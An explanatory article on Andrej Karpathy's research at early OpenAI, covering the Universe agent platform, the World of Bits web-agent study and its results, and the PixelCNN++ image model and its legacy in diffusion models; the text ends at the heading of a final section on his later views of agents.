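# Andrej Karpathy's research at OpenAI, 2015–2017, and his later judgments on AI agents

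## Karpathy's role at early OpenAI and the Universe platform

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and teacher, was one of OpenAI's first research staff. He joined at the end of 2015, when OpenAI was a new non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, and left for the carmaker Tesla in 2017. He is credited on three projects from those years. Universe was a platform for training agents, which are programs that observe an environment and choose actions to reach a goal. World of Bits was the part of Universe that dealt with web pages. PixelCNN++ was a model that generates images. Karpathy later came to see the agent work of that period as premature, and the history of Universe partly explains why.

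Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, though the press often calls him a co-founder. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) uses both terms, with "founding member" in the text. In its launch announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) named Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, and seven "other founding members", all research engineers or scientists, including Karpathy. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs. Karpathy's website also describes him as "a research scientist and a founding member". He was one of the first researchers, and nothing in the announcement indicates that he helped fund or govern the organisation. The terms are used loosely, though, and John Schulman, another of the seven, is usually called a co-founder.

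The website dates Karpathy's time at OpenAI to 2015–2017, while an older page he kept at Stanford gives 2016–2017, probably because the announcement came in December and the work began in the new year. He then ran AI at Tesla until 2022 and returned to OpenAI in 2023. He left again a year later to start an education company, Eureka Labs (Roytburg, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*), and joined Anthropic in May 2026.

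### Agents, rewards and Atari games

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. The environment, which may be a game, a web page or a whole desktop, gives the agent an observation. The agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation, sometimes with a reward, which is a number that measures success. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the agent by trial and error in this loop, making actions that lead to reward more likely.

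One common family of RL methods, policy gradients, fits in a line of mathematics. A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ when the agent observes $s$. The agent plays one episode, adds up its rewards to a total $R$, and then, for every action it took, nudges the weights in the direction

$$R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

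After a high-scoring episode, this method makes every action in it more probable, including the mistakes. Over many thousands of episodes, the effects of luck average out and the useful actions become more probable.

If $R$ is zero, the nudge is also zero, and the agent learns nothing from the episode. This makes sparse reward a problem, because an agent acting at random almost never receives one. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) gives the shooting game Gradius as an example of the opposite, dense reward, because every enemy hit earns points and an agent can learn even from clumsy play. Rewards are much rarer on a web form. On a screen of 1024 by 768 pixels, a random click lands on a button of 100 by 30 pixels about once in 262 tries. If a task needs three such buttons in the right order, and any wrong click fails it, an untrained agent succeeds about once in 18 million attempts.

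Behavioral cloning is a way around this. A computer records a person doing the task, and ordinary supervised training then teaches the network to choose what the person chose in the same situation. The method needs no reward, but people have to supply the demonstrations, and the agent has little guidance in situations the demonstrators never encountered.

Games suited RL because most of them keep score, which provides a reward that nobody has to design, and because an agent can lose a million times without harming anyone. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a network, trained at the London company DeepMind, that learned seven Atari games and beat human players at three, though it failed badly where rewards were sparse. By February 2015 Kumaran and Hassabis were presenting DeepMind's work in *From Pixels to Actions* as an answer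 to the general question of how an agent could learn a task from scratch with only the pixels, the controls and the score. Karpathy spent the summer of 2015 as an intern on DeepMind's deep RL team, working with Volodymyr Mnih and Koray Kavukcuoglu.

A collection of Atari games became the standard test for reinforcement learning, and other companies soon built richer ones. Microsoft opened a version of Minecraft to AI researchers in July 2016, and DeepMind released a 3D world on 3 December. None of the agents trained in these environments could apply what they had learned to a new one. In Scientific American's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo pointed out that a network that had learned to navigate one maze could not navigate another, even if only the colour had changed.

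### How Universe worked

OpenAI released Universe on 5 December 2016, two days after DeepMind released its world. Universe built on Gym, a toolkit from April of that year that gave RL environments a common programming interface. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Universe* (2016), any program could become a Gym environment, and researchers needed no access to its source code or internals. The agent would use a screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does.

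The post's running example is a Flash racing game, Dusk Drive. The game runs in a Docker container, a sealed package containing a program and everything it needs to run. When the container starts, it launches two servers. One is a remote desktop using VNC, a standard system for operating a computer from another machine. The other is a control program, which opens a Chrome browser at the game's page and clicks through the menus until play begins. The Universe library, running alongside the agent, then connects to the remote desktop. It sends the agent the screen as an array of pixels up to 60 times a second, and the agent returns a list of events, such as a press of the up arrow or a click at some position.

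The reward travelled over a second network connection, which also carried diagnostics and control messages. Obtaining it was difficult because every Flash game stored its score in its own way, whereas a researcher working with an Atari game can read the score from the machine's memory. Many Flash games showed the score on the screen, but off-the-shelf text recognition struggled with the odd fonts, moving backgrounds and flashing effects, so OpenAI built its own neural network to read the number. This neural network ran inside the container, and the control program sent the result to the agent.

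Universe agents worked through the screen of a remote desktop, so a person could play any of the same environments and give researchers a human score for comparison. Researchers could record a demonstration for behavioral cloning just by saving the desktop's traffic, and they could watch an agent during training by connecting a second viewer to the same desktop.

But the design also meant that a Universe environment kept running whether or not the agent had chosen its next action, whereas a conventional RL environment pauses until the agent acts. In the code repository, OpenAI warned users that an agent could take no "thinking breaks". Observations also arrived late, by an amount that varied with the network.

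### The launch figures

The release contained about 1,000 environments, nearly all of them Flash games that OpenAI had selected from more than 30,000. Only 100 of the Flash games had a reward function. The rest could supply human demonstrations or raw experience but had no reward for reinforcement learning to optimise. Atari games and 80 small browser tasks brought the number of environments with a reward to a few hundred. The announcement also listed Grand Theft Auto V as part of the release, but the repository's notes described it as a planned integration.

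Over the public internet, an agent's reaction time averaged 150 milliseconds: 110 for the picture to arrive, 10 to compute an action and 30 for the action to take effect. OpenAI compared this with a human average of about 250 milliseconds. Within a single machine, the agent's reaction time fell to 40 milliseconds.

To check that an agent could learn despite such delays, OpenAI used Pong, one of the easiest Atari games, running at four times its normal speed. The starter agent released with the platform scored +17 after an hour of training, on a scale from −21 to 21. Humans scored −11 at the same speed because the game was too fast for them, so the comparison is a poor measure of skill. The test did show that the system worked and that a standard RL algorithm could learn precise timing through a remote desktop with irregular lag.

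In other environments, the early results depended on how often the agents received rewards. RL worked on several racing games after some routine adjustments. On some browser tasks, the agents could not find the reward by exploring, so OpenAI solved those tasks with behavioral cloning from human demonstrations. An agent for the online game slither.io typically played 32 copies of the game at once. It observed each copy only five times a second because the algorithms of the day were poor at connecting an action with a consequence many steps later.

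### One agent for every task

Each of these agents had learned its own game or task, but OpenAI's stated goal was a single agent that could use its experience across Universe to master unfamiliar, difficult environments quickly. The launch post called this "a major step towards general intelligence". RL researchers started every agent from nothing and let it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials", whereas a person who picks up a new game already knows what a button, an enemy or a score looks like. OpenAI reasoned that an agent that practised on enough different tasks might also acquire knowledge it could reuse. Brockman told MIT Technology Review, in *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), that success should be tested on tasks so varied that an agent good at all of them must have learned something general.

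OpenAI modeled Universe on ImageNet, the image collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had designed to be nearly impossible for the software of its time. Li had supervised Karpathy's doctorate, and he was a co-author of the paper on the ImageNet competition. Error rates on ImageNet fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, and OpenAI hoped that Universe would bring similar progress in agents. On launch day, OpenAI's Jack Clark argued in his newsletter, *Import AI*, that the scarce resource in AI was shifting from fixed datasets to environments and computing power. The later essay *The Second Half* describes OpenAI's initial plan as first deciding which environment was worth solving, then looking for the algorithm.

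The platform drew doubts from the start. Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning specialist then at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed it but did not expect it to lead to fully general AI. She told MIT Technology Review that an agent learning by trial and error must make many errors, and that outside a sandbox people bear the consequences. She gave the example of an agent that fails a million students before it works out how to teach fractions.

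The launch credits for Universe list Karpathy in two of eleven areas of work. He is named first of five under World of Bits, ahead of Tianlin Shi, Linxi Fan, Jonathan Hernandez and Percy Liang, and he shares documentation and communications with Clark and Catherine Olsson. Other people built the core infrastructure, integrated the games and trained the first agents.

### What became of it

OpenAI promised a benchmark for transfer learning, the reuse of experience on new tasks, "in upcoming weeks". The transfer test it eventually announced came sixteen months later, on 5 April 2018, and ran on different software. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) does not mention an earlier benchmark for Universe, but it briefly explains why the platform had failed to give good results: its environments ran asynchronously and could run only in real time, and reading the state of a game from the screen was often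 unreliable. The Universe repository now opens with a notice that the code is deprecated and that Gym Retro is its successor. The notice links to the contest, so it dates from April 2018 at the earliest, months after Karpathy had joined Tesla.

Gym Retro returned to the Atari approach. It ran console games in emulators, which can advance one frame at a time, and read rewards from known locations in the game's memory. This fixed all three faults. Gym Retro was less general than Universe, because an emulator for Sega and Nintendo consoles can't be used to train agents on a browser, a spreadsheet or an email client. Within two months it had over 1,000 games, about as many environments as Universe had started with, but the project did not include Universe's goal of having agents use ordinary software.

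The contest also suggests that Universe's unreliable engineering was a real handicap but not its main problem. Entrants trained their agents on some levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and then had about 18 hours of play, or a million time steps, on each new level. Practice on the training levels nearly doubled the test score of PPO, a standard RL algorithm, but OpenAI's own baseline agents stayed far below people who had practised for two hours and then played each test level for one hour. In the results OpenAI published in June, the winning entry scored 4,692 out of a theoretical 10,000. These agents had to transfer what they learned only between levels of one game, with the same character and physics, while Universe required transfer from racing games to flight bookings.

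Schulman, who worked on Gym Retro and invented PPO, considers Universe a deeply correct idea that came too early, perhaps by a decade, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a December 2025 interview. He recalled that the system was unwieldy and that models trained jointly on many environments did not generalise. In an earlier conversation with the podcaster Robin Chauhan, he said that OpenAI had tried to do everything in the browser from pixels, which "obviously didn't work very well", and abandoned the idea for a few years. He said it became feasible again once language models were good enough to work with the text of a web page.

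## World of Bits: training agents to use web pages with mouse and keyboard

World of Bits was the part of Universe closest to the work people do at a computer. Its agents clicked buttons, filled in forms and looked up answers on web pages. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) presented the work in *World of Bits* at the International Conference on Machine Learning that August. Karpathy wrote the paper with the four colleagues credited with him at Universe's launch, two of whom, Tianlin Shi and Percy Liang, worked at Stanford University.

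### Why web pages

Shi and colleagues argued that games, although they had greatly sped up reinforcement learning, are closed worlds. A game contains only what its designer put in, while the photographs and texts used in computer vision and language research were made by people for their own purposes and so contain whatever people happen to care about. Websites are more like photographs, and together they cover a large share of what people use computers for.

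In October 2025, Karpathy explained his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said he had always been "a bit suspicious of games" as a route to general AI. He wanted an agent that could do knowledge work, as an accountant does, and he didn't see how games would lead to that. He was recalling this nine years later, after language models had overtaken game-playing agents, so his account may be tidier than his thinking at the time, but it fits his choice of project. He also described the web agent to Patel as "my project at OpenAI". His name comes first in the Universe credits too, but Shi's comes first on the paper, and in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work.

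In its launch post for Universe, OpenAI imagined agents that would manage email and calendars, complete Khan Academy lessons and do paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that World of Bits could inspire an AI that did many useful everyday chores.

Websites are awkward for training agents because, unlike games, they change often and don't keep score. An airline's site changes its prices daily and its layout now and then, and it has no score to show whether an agent has found the flight its user wanted. An agent practising on the live site would also flood it with requests and might buy tickets. So the researchers had to find a large and varied set of tasks, give each one a clear reward, and keep the pages from changing.

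### Three sets of tasks

They built three collections, which differ in how much realism they give up for control.

MiniWoB, short for Mini World of Bits, consists of 100 small synthetic pages, 80 of which OpenAI had released with Universe. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by a Stanford group that included Shi and Liang, describes the public version. Each page measures 160 by 210 pixels and comes with a written instruction. In the easiest tasks the agent clicks a particular button, and in one of the harder ones it replies to a contact in a mock email program. A few tasks have little to do with the web, such as computing the angle between two lines or solving an algebra problem. Most give a single reward at the end, for success or failure. OpenAI thought of MiniWoB as an analogue of MNIST, the collection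 of handwritten digits on which researchers test image-recognition methods before moving to harder images.

FormWoB used four real airline booking sites. The researchers recorded the traffic between browser and website and then replayed it, so that an agent saw the real page but could not affect the airline's live site or buy anything. The agent received the details of a flight and had to fill in the search form. Its reward was the share of form fields that matched the request, so three correct fields out of four would earn 0.75. A replayed site only approximates the original, because the recording has no real response to requests that were not made during recording.

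For QAWoB, the researchers paid crowdworkers to write questions answerable on a website and to show how to find the answers with mouse and keyboard. The questions were templates with blanks. One might be "What is the cheapest hotel in ___?", which yields a new query for every city. The crowdworkers produced 521 templates and 11,650 answered queries. An agent that reached the right page earned a reward only if it clicked the page element containing the right answer.

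QAWoB was the most ambitious of the three because anyone with a browser could add a task by contributing a question and a demonstration, so a programmer didn't have to write each one. Its all-or-nothing reward also made it the hardest to learn by trial and error.

### The agent and its training

At each step the agent received the page's pixels and its DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's structured list of the elements on the page, with their text and positions. A convolutional network, the standard kind of network for images, processed the pixels. A separate procedure compared the text of each DOM element with the words of the query and marked the positions of the matches on an overlay, which the network used along with the pixels.

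The agent acted by choosing a cursor position, a mouse action and a key action. Choosing among all 33,600 pixels of a MiniWoB page would have been more precise than necessary, so the researchers limited the cursor to a 20-by-20 grid of 400 positions over the page.

Training began with behavioral cloning. For each state $s$ in a demonstration, the procedure nudged the network's weights in the direction

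$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^{*} \mid s),$$

where $a^{*}$ is the action the person took. This is the policy-gradient update with the reward fixed at 1 and the person's action in place of the agent's own.

Reinforcement learning came second, with an algorithm called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Several copies of the agent practise in parallel, and the network has an extra output, $V(s)$, that estimates how much reward usually follows from state $s$. The update then becomes

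$$\bigl(R_t - V(s_t)\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward the agent collects from step $t$ onwards. An action becomes more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less. This reduces the influence of luck, but A3C needs occasional successes as much as the simpler method does: if every attempt fails, $V$ settles at the value of failure and the difference in brackets shrinks to zero.

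### How rare a lucky success is

A simplified calculation gives an idea of why the agent needed demonstrations. Suppose it has 1,200 possible actions at every step, for instance three mouse actions at each of the 400 cursor positions, and a task requires five exact actions in a row. An agent choosing at random succeeds with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{1200}\right)^{5} \approx 4 \times 10^{-16},$$

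or about 4 times in $10^{16}$ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, it would wait nearly 80,000 years for its first reward.

The chance of success is higher on real pages, because a button usually covers several grid positions, the steps of some tasks can be done in any order, and many stray clicks do no harm. Even if ten of the 400 positions count as correct at each step, the chance is only about one in 25 billion.

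Demonstrations help far more. If cloning raises the probability of a right action to one half at every step, the agent completes all five steps about once in 32 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to learn from. If cloning raises the probability only to one in ten, the agent succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, which is slow but possible for a program running many copies. A modest improvement in imitation can therefore decide whether reinforcement learning works at all, and longer tasks require better imitation.

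### Results

Shi and colleagues reported success rates as a percentage of the human rate on the same tasks. Across MiniWoB, an agent acting at random reached 20.8%. The trained agent reached 24.8% after behavioral cloning and 34.8% after reinforcement learning.

The random agent scored higher than the odds above would suggest, probably because many MiniWoB tasks take only a click or two on a tiny page with few things to click. The 34.8% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since random clicking achieved more than half of it without any learning. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2017 system used ten minutes of demonstrations per task, about 200 on average, which comes to about 17 hours of human work for the whole set. Cloning those demonstrations raised the score by only four percentage points. Liu and colleagues also noted that in the 2017 experiments, an agent with this head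 start often did no better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

Performance varied sharply around this average, depending on the kind of task. The trained agent reached 48.5% of the human rate on tasks that needed only clicks, 7.8% on tasks that needed both mouse and keyboard, and 4.3% on compound tasks, which combine several interactions. This is roughly what one would expect with sparse rewards, since the agent learned where it could stumble on the reward early and hardly learned at all elsewhere. Shi and colleagues counted 26 of the 100 tasks as solved, but a task needed only half the human success rate to count. That threshold seems too low to show mastery of a task such as using a date picker or an email program.

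On the airline sites, the agents reached 20–30% of human level on queries they had trained on and 16% on new ones. Because FormWoB gives partial credit, an agent could score in this range by getting a field or two right on most attempts, without ever searching for the flight its user wanted. The gap suggests that the agents had partly memorised particular bookings, although they did badly even on the queries they had trained on.

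QAWoB showed that crowdworkers could produce many questions and demonstrations. But the researchers tested agents on only four of its websites, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent could learn from a collection of that size.

"World of Bits" reports in its abstract that its agents "can successfully complete a range of our web-based tasks". That is true of the simpler clicking tasks, but the paper concludes, as quoted by the news site The Decoder, that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". OpenAI returned to the problem years later under the codename "World of Bits 2".

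### Language supplied by hand

Even these scores depended a good deal on help that the researchers built in. A person who reads "Find me a flight from Boston to Seattle on 12 March" has to work out which word is the destination, find the right box, and type it in, but the 2017 agent did very little of this.

First, its queries came already split into slots. The agent received something close to a filled-in record, with Boston under departure, Seattle under destination and 12 March under date, so it did not have to work out from a sentence what the user had asked for.

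The agent located the relevant parts of a page by edit distance, which counts the letters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one word into another. "Depart" and "Departure" count as similar because they are only three letters apart. The measure ignores meaning, so it treats "From" and "Departure" as dissimilar even though they label the same box on a booking form, and it doesn't match "12/03" with "12 March". The overlay pointed the agent to the right spot when the site's designers happened to use the user's words. Otherwise, the network had to learn from its few examples which box was which, without any general knowledge of English.

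Typing worked in a similar way. The agent had a key action that typed the next letter of a chosen slot. To enter "Seattle", it had to pick the destination slot and repeat the action seven times, so it didn't need to learn how to spell Seattle or that Seattle is a city.

These were sensible choices in 2017, since a network that had to learn English from a few hundred demonstrations would have learned nothing else. But they matter when interpreting the results, because the researchers had done most of the reading and all of the spelling for the agents. On typing tasks, the agents only had to click in the right box, keep typing until the word was complete, and move on to the next box, yet they still fell far short of people.

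### Leaving the demonstrated path

The agents failed mainly because they could not recover once they reached a state that the demonstrations didn't contain, a known weakness of behavioral cloning. Suppose an agent clicks slightly too low and opens a calendar that covers half the form. None of the demonstrators did that, so none showed how to close it, and the agent has to choose its next action on a page unlike any it trained on. That action is more likely to be wrong, and may take the agent even further from the states in the demonstrations.

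An agent that picks the right action 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake finishes a five-step task in 77% of attempts but a thirty-step task in only 21%. Filling in a booking form letter by letter can easily take thirty steps. This compounding of errors partly explains why scores fell so sharply once a task involved the keyboard.

Reinforcement learning should fix this, because an agent that practises makes its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. But the agent learns that closing the calendar was a good idea only if it then completes the rest of the form and receives the reward, which almost never happened on long tasks.

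Liu and colleagues observed such failures in an agent they trained in the same two stages, on ten demonstrations per task. When the task was to tick checkboxes, the agent tended to press Submit before it had ticked all the required boxes. This was probably because every demonstration ended with a click on Submit, while the boxes varied, so Submit was the action the network had learned best. At other times the agent ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly. In both cases it had picked up habits from the demonstrations without learning the purpose of the clicks.

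They stopped copying the demonstrations and used them to narrow the search instead. From a recording of someone forwarding an email, their program derived an outline: click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, click "Send". The outline doesn't specify which email or which address. The agent explores by trying actions that fit each step, and a second, more capable network learns from the attempts that succeed. If each of the four steps leaves five actions to choose from, a random attempt succeeds once in 625 tries, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to do well.

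The second network also took the page's DOM as input instead of its pixels, so it could combine information from a checkbox and the label beside it. With both changes, the new agent beat the 2017 one on 38 of the 40 tasks compared, though Liu and colleagues had left out the other 40 public tasks because their agent lacked the actions for them. The actions it did have made the tasks easier, because it chose among page elements instead of positions on a grid and could copy a whole phrase from the instruction into a box in one action. The 2017 agent needed thirteen keypresses to enter "San Francisco", and could get any of them wrong.

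## PixelCNN++: predicting images one pixel at a time

Karpathy's third OpenAI project, PixelCNN++, did not involve agents. It is a neural network that learns from a collection of photographs to generate new ones by predicting each pixel from the pixels before it. It needs no rewards or demonstrations, because every photograph already contains the correct value of each pixel. Karpathy now holds that large language models had to come before useful agents. Those models learn from text in much the same way as PixelCNN++ learns from photographs, so its method is closer to what later worked than the web agents' methods were.

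Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues described the model in *PixelCNN++* in January 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations that year. Karpathy is the second of four authors, after Tim Salimans and before Xi Chen and Diederik Kingma. They don't say who did what, and the notes to the code, which survive in rems75's copy, *pixel-cnn++*, also credit Yaroslav Bulatov. The group had written the program for its own research, and *PixelCNN++* mostly explains how the new model differs from an existing one, PixelCNN.

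### An image as a sequence

An autoregressive model generates data piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. For an image with $n$ pixels, taken row by row from the top left, it writes the probability of the whole image as a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

The chain rule of probability expresses an image's probability as the product of each pixel's probability given the pixels before it. This holds exactly for any image and any fixed pixel order. The only approximation is the network's estimate of each factor. Training adjusts the network to give real images a higher probability. To generate an image, the program samples the first pixel from the predicted distribution, feeds it back into the network, samples the second, and so on.

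A 32-by-32-pixel photograph, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, gives the network 3,072 predictions to learn from. A World of Bits agent usually got a single reward, most often zero, at the end of an episode.

van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced two such models at DeepMind. PixelRNN passes information along from pixel to pixel, which is accurate but slow. PixelCNN uses a convolutional network, which computes its output at each position from a patch of surrounding pixels. Such a patch would normally include the pixel to be predicted and those after it, so the network could simply copy the answer. To prevent this, the researchers set the weights for those pixels to zero, a technique called masking. PixelCNN can then make all its predictions for a training image at once, although it still has to generate new images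 one pixel at a time.

As a side effect, the masks hid up to a quarter of the earlier pixels that the network should have been able to use. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) removed this blind spot by running two stacks of layers, one for the rows above and one for the current row. The resulting model, Gated PixelCNN, nearly matched PixelRNN on small photographs, and on a larger collection it needed less than half the training time. Salimans and colleagues started from this version.

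### The five changes

The most original change in PixelCNN++ is in how the network expresses a prediction. A colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and PixelCNN treated these as 256 separate categories, each with its own probability (a 256-way softmax). Nothing in this design encodes that 128 is close to 127, so the network has to learn this from examples. It also learns to assign zero probability to any value that never occurs in training.

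Salimans and colleagues assumed instead that each value comes from a continuous brightness, rounded to the nearest whole number. The network describes this brightness with a mixture of $K$ bell-shaped logistic curves, where curve $i$ has weight $\pi_i$, centre $\mu_i$ and width $s_i$. The probability of a value $x$ is the area under the mixture between $x-0.5$ and $x+0.5$:

$$P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i \left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{x+0.5-\mu_i}{s_i}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{x-0.5-\mu_i}{s_i}\right)\right],$$

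where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With a single curve centred on 128 and a width of 2, the value 128 gets $\sigma(0.25) - \sigma(-0.25) \approx 0.124$. The same calculation gives 0.098 for 130 and 0.001 for 140. If the true value turns out to be 130, training moves the curve towards 130, and 129 and 131 become more likely too.

At the ends of the range, the formula assigns all the area below 0.5 to the value 0 and all the area above 254.5 to the value 255. This suits real photographs, in which 255 is much more common than 254, presumably because bright areas are often overexposed. The model needs several curves because the next pixel may belong to, for instance, either a dark object or the bright sky behind it, but about five proved enough. Each curve takes ten numbers per pixel for all three colours together, so five curves take 50, compared with 768 for three 256-way softmaxes.

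The second change simplified how the model handles colour. PixelCNN split every layer into three groups so that it could predict red, then green from red, then blue from both. PixelCNN++ runs the deep network once per pixel and relates the colours with simple arithmetic. It shifts the centre of the green curve in proportion to the red value, and the centre of the blue curve in proportion to the red and green values.

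A small convolution covers only a few neighbouring pixels, so the third change in PixelCNN++ is to halve the height and width of its internal image twice, then enlarge it back to full size. Each halving lets the same convolution span a larger part of the picture with a quarter of the computation. Shrinking loses detail, so the fourth change adds short-cut connections that carry the detail directly from the early layers to the late layers of the same size. Salimans and colleagues noted the resemblance to U-Net, a 2015 network for outlining structures in medical images.

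Finally, PixelCNN++ used the standard technique of dropout, switching off a random half of the network's units at each training step to discourage it from memorising the training images.

### The score and what it depends on

The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The score is the average of $-\log_2 P$ over all the colour values, or sub-pixels, in images the network has not trained on. PixelCNN++ reached 2.92 bits per sub-pixel, a record at the time, compared with 3.00 for PixelRNN and 3.03 for Gated PixelCNN.

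The score indicates how far an image can be compressed without loss, because a compression program can use the network's probabilities. A raw CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits, eight for each of its 3,072 values. With PixelCNN++ it would take about 8,970, some 250 fewer than with PixelRNN. A score of 2.92 also means that the network gave the correct value a probability of about 13% (as a geometric average), compared with 0.4% for random guessing.

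Salimans and colleagues then removed some of the changes one at a time. Without the rounding, the same mixture of curves scored 3.11. Part of the difference rounding made may not be real, because 3.11 is only an upper limit on that model's bits. The difference still helps explain why the PixelRNN researchers had chosen a softmax, which scored 3.06 in their tests, while a continuous mixture did worse, at 3.22.

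Putting the softmax back into PixelCNN++ slowed training, even though it allowed more kinds of distribution. Without the short-cuts, the network failed to train, probably because it had no other way to recover the detail lost in shrinking. Without dropout, it memorised the training images. Its score fell below 2.0 on those images but rose above 6.0 on the test images, and it generated poor pictures. The researchers did not test every change separately, so it is not possible to tell from these experiments how much each of the five contributed to the overall gain.

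Another experiment casts doubt on how well the score measures image quality. Salimans and colleagues built smaller versions that predicted each pixel only from nearby ones. One used a block of 15 by 8 pixels above and seven pixels to the left, or 127 of the image's 1,024 pixels. With enough layers it scored 3.03, as good as Gated PixelCNN, but its images had no global structure. Their textures and edges were plausible but did not form an animal or a vehicle. A network can evidently get most of its score by continuing local patterns.

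### From PixelCNN++ to diffusion models

The design of the network outlasted the method it was built for. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a different approach, diffusion, could generate high-quality images. A diffusion model starts from a photograph $x_0$ and adds a little random noise a thousand times, until nothing else is left. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ in a partly noisy image $x_t$ by minimising

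$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2.$$

To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

The estimate has to be the same size as the image, and a network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it can produce an output of that size. Ho and colleagues state in their appendix that their network "follows the backbone of PixelCNN++". They took out the masks, since a network that removes noise may use the whole image, changed the normalisation, and added attention layers, which relate distant parts of an image. They kept the short-cuts. On CIFAR-10 they also kept some dropout, because without it their images had flaws like those of an overfitted PixelCNN++. For the last step, they computed the probability of a pixel value as PixelCNN++ does, as the area under a curve between two rounding limits, but used a Gaussian curve instead of the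 logistic mixture.

According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), their choice made the U-Net the default network for diffusion models, including the one behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, though newer models are moving to transformers, the type of network used in language models. PixelCNN++ deserves some of the credit because it showed that a U-Net worked well for generating images and its code was public, though it did not introduce the U-Net.

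In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) used PixelCNN++ to find out what information about an image a classifier retains at each layer. They trained it to generate images that fit a given layer's output. Images generated from the first layer were almost identical to the original, while those from a late layer varied in detail but kept the colours and the overall scene.

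### Likelihood and pixel prediction since 2017

The CIFAR-10 record did not last long. PixelSNAIL, which added attention to the same approach, scored 2.85, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). By 2025, diffusion models held the best scores. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reported 2.49 for its own model and listed 2.35 for another, W-PCDM.

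Researchers now usually judge image generators by the images they produce, often with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones. These CIFAR-10 results, collected by Ho and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, show that the two measures can rank models very differently. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Bits per sub-pixel | FID |
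|---|---|---|
| Gated PixelCNN | 3.03 | 65.93 |
| Ho and colleagues' diffusion model | at most 3.75 | 3.17 |
| W-PCDM, trained for likelihood | 2.35 | 6.23 |
| W-PCDM, trained for image quality | 10.31 | 2.42 |

The last model produced the best pictures of the four, although its score is worse than the 8 bits of blind guessing. This is probably because more than half of the model's bits, as Ho and colleagues found, described differences of about one brightness level in 255, which nobody can see. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a network recognises the kind of picture it trained on. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, a 2026 paper, discusses a known fault in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images, apparently because the house-number photographs are simpler.

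Autoregressive image generation is still doing well, but most models no longer predict pixels. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) traces the shift from pixel predictors such as PixelCNN++ to models that compress an image into a much shorter sequence of tokens, each standing for a patch or feature, and predict those. One such model, in *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling* (2026), reached an FID of 0.99 on 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images, ahead of the best diffusion models. Predicting the raw pixels of an image that size would mean predicting 196,608 colour values, 64 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) identifies computing power, more than a shortage of images, as the main obstacle to pixel-by-pixel modelling, and forecasts that the approach will become feasible within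 five years.

### The kinship with language models

The product formula for images also describes a large language model if "pixel" is replaced by "token", meaning a word or part of a word. Both kinds of model are trained to predict the next item, and the training data contain the correct answer. OpenAI made this comparison in June 2016, when its post *Generative models* likened PixelRNN to "plugging the pixels of the image into a char-rnn". Char-rnn, a program Karpathy had released the year before, generates text one character at a time.

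The main novelty of PixelCNN++ was replacing the softmax with curves over brightness values, which works because a brightness of 128 is close to 129. This method does not carry over to text, because tokens 128 and 129 in a language model's vocabulary may have nothing in common. Language models therefore kept the softmax.

The two kinds of model also learn different things from prediction. In the same post, OpenAI hoped that generative models would learn the natural features of their data, and it listed pretraining among their uses. Salimans and colleagues measured only likelihood and the look of the images, so they did not test whether PixelCNN++ had learned anything another system could reuse. Their small-window experiment suggests that learning local detail helps most in predicting pixels. Local patterns such as spelling also help in predicting text, but a network can't reliably complete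 "The flight departs from Boston and arrives in" without some grasp of what the sentence is about. The 2017 web agents lacked that kind of knowledge when they failed to match "From" with "Departure".

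## Karpathy's later judgments on agents, checked against results

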